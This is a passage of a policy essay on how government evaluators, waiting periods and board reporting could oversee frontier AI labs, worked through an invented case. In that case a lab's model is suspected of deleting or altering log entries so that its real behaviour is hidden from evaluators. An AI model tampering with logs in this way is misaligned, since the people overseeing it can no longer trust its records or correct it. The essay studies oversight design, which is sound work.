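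Congress could avoid federal pay rules by using a private body under government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) already oversees stockbrokers this way, and Lawfare notes that Congress has used the model for other industries where technology moves faster than agencies can. However, the labs would pay their own evaluators. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in 2008 after taking fees from the companies whose debts they rated. The three writers would use industry money to fund shared testing tools, but not the people who define what counts as safe.

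LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the usual case for private verifiers is that agencies understand AI systems less well than the labs do. But private verifiers would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. Khan thinks that with so few labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry.

Evaluators could also use AI to read more than six people can. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests having a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, search its data for possible violations. In the invented case, the lab's best model would be a poor choice because the evaluators suspect it of altering logs. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where it relied on one of the models it was investigating. A weaker model from another company might be safer,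 if the lab could run it without sending its logs outside.

### Keeping the lab's secrets

The model's weights can stay on the lab's premises, but the six evaluators would still see other secrets. AI Frontiers proposes giving inspectors read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. This would keep an evaluator from accidentally disrupting a training run, but she could still remember or photograph a valuable training method.

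AI Frontiers plays down this risk, arguing that secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research and company Slack channels, and that foreign governments can steal much of the rest. It makes this argument in a proposal for the US and China to inspect each other's labs, where the danger of espionage would be far greater than with American evaluators. But another leak could still do harm. An agency with early access to every lab's models would let a thief break into one organization instead of five, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

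The agency could reduce the danger by leaving each lab's detailed records on the lab's own computers and sending headquarters only the findings and the test methods. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. In the invented case, the public might learn that the agency had delayed an internal deployment because of unreliable logs, but not what the model could do.

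The evaluators' security work could also benefit the lab. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible system in which the government inspects the largest developers in person and tries to break into their systems to find weaknesses. It also suggests opening the government's background checks to lab staff. The same checks should apply to evaluators and to a government director, who would know the company's strategy but fewer of its technical secrets.

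### Decisions that won't wait

The lab's chief executive can approve the expansion in a day, the safety team needs three weeks to resolve its doubt, and the board meets every eight weeks. How fast the agency acts depends on the procedures Congress gives it and on whether its officials are willing to use them.

The White House accord sets a December deadline for hiring auditors but no deadline for them to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This leaves the timing problem unsolved, because the lab in the example could hire its auditor on time and still expand the model's role before the auditor had looked at the test.

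Congress could instead make the lab wait before a few important decisions. For example, a lab might have to give evaluators ten working days' notice before letting a model run more than a tenth of the lab's research. The evaluators could extend the wait once, by up to four weeks, if they gave written reasons. Only the head of the agency could stop the plan for longer. The safety team would then have time for its comparison even if officials in Washington hadn't made up their minds.

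The limit protects the lab too. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* notes that labs recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Delaying internal use doesn't immediately cost the lab sales, but it could slow work on its next model. An open-ended wait would also give evaluators a lot of power over a company without requiring them to justify it. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* accepts that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily, but concludes that this risk doesn't outweigh the benefits of supervision.

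A waiting period helps only if the evaluators can use it. If the six evaluators were already busy with another model in week 6, the ten days could pass without anyone repeating the test.

### Connecting the evaluators to the board

The evaluators had the evidence in week 2, but the board, which had the authority to delay the plan, learned about the test only from the managers' papers in week 7. A law could connect the evaluators to the board without giving the government a vote.

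It could let the evaluators address the board within a week of making a serious finding, without showing managers their presentation first. They would answer questions and leave before the directors voted. The directors would hear about the unexplained deletions in week 4, from people who had repeated the test, while the model was still running only 5% of the experiments.

Presenting evidence to the board could affect its decision as much as having a vote. Suppose each of the ten ordinary directors independently has a 30% chance of supporting a delay. A motion to delay needs six votes, so it passes about 5% of the time. Adding a government director who always votes for delay raises that to 15%, because the motion then needs only five of the other ten votes. If the evaluators' evidence instead raised each ordinary director's chance of supporting a delay to 40%, the motion would pass 17% of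 the time without a government director. Real directors influence one another, and a government director could also persuade them, so these figures show only that a modest change in ten people's opinions can matter more than one extra vote.

The law could also require the board to reply in writing within ten days, accepting the finding or explaining why not, and bar the lab from expanding the project until the board replied. The directors couldn't later claim they hadn't been told. Under the White House's September accord, each company's board will have a committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies aim to hold a first committee meeting by the end of January 2027, Stan reports. Requiring a public or confidential reply to each serious finding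 would be a natural next step, although a board could get into the habit of sending a standard refusal.

The evaluators would still have missed the discussion in week 1, when the board approved the computing power. A board observer from the agency could have told them about it that day, and they could have planned their own test before the model finished training. She would need an explicit right to report back to the agency. Managers might have the important conversation before she arrived, as they might with a government director, but she would have no vote for them to cite in defense of the decision.

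A single inspectorate covering every lab could help with the test. In week 3, its headquarters might discover that another lab's model had deleted log entries after similar instructions, and that separate records had shown whether it did the same in real work. That wouldn't prove what this model was doing, but the evaluators would know where to look first. A team that knew only one lab couldn't make this comparison, and neither could a director bound to keep her company's secrets.

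An inspectorate that wrote the safety standards, ran the tests and judged the results could also repeat its mistakes at every lab. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar objection to a 2026 executive order, which lets the head of the National Security Agency both set the standard for identifying the most capable models and decide which models meet it. The paper recommends having federally funded research centres check the assessments, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. In the invented case, one of these centres could review the disputed test during the waiting period.

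### A seat at the table

The main objection to a government seat is that the government would help make decisions that it later has to judge, a problem India's central bank has had in some form for decades. The vote for the 30% compromise shows how this could happen even with an honest director and a sensible proposal. Putting the director and the evaluators in separate departments would help, but the lab could still tell a court or the public that the government had agreed.

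Supporters of a board seat can reply that an inspector who has no say in the board's discussions will object too late. By the time she has written her finding, the chief executive may have promised the plan to investors, given people new jobs and reserved the computers. A government director can object in week 1, before any of this happens.

That is a good argument for joining the board's discussions early, but most of it applies equally to an observer who can speak. A vote can change the outcome only when the other directors are almost evenly divided. In the earlier example, where each of the ten other directors has a 30% chance of supporting a delay, they would split five to five about one time in ten. Congress would have to decide whether having a deciding vote that often justifies making the government share responsibility for every plan its director supports.
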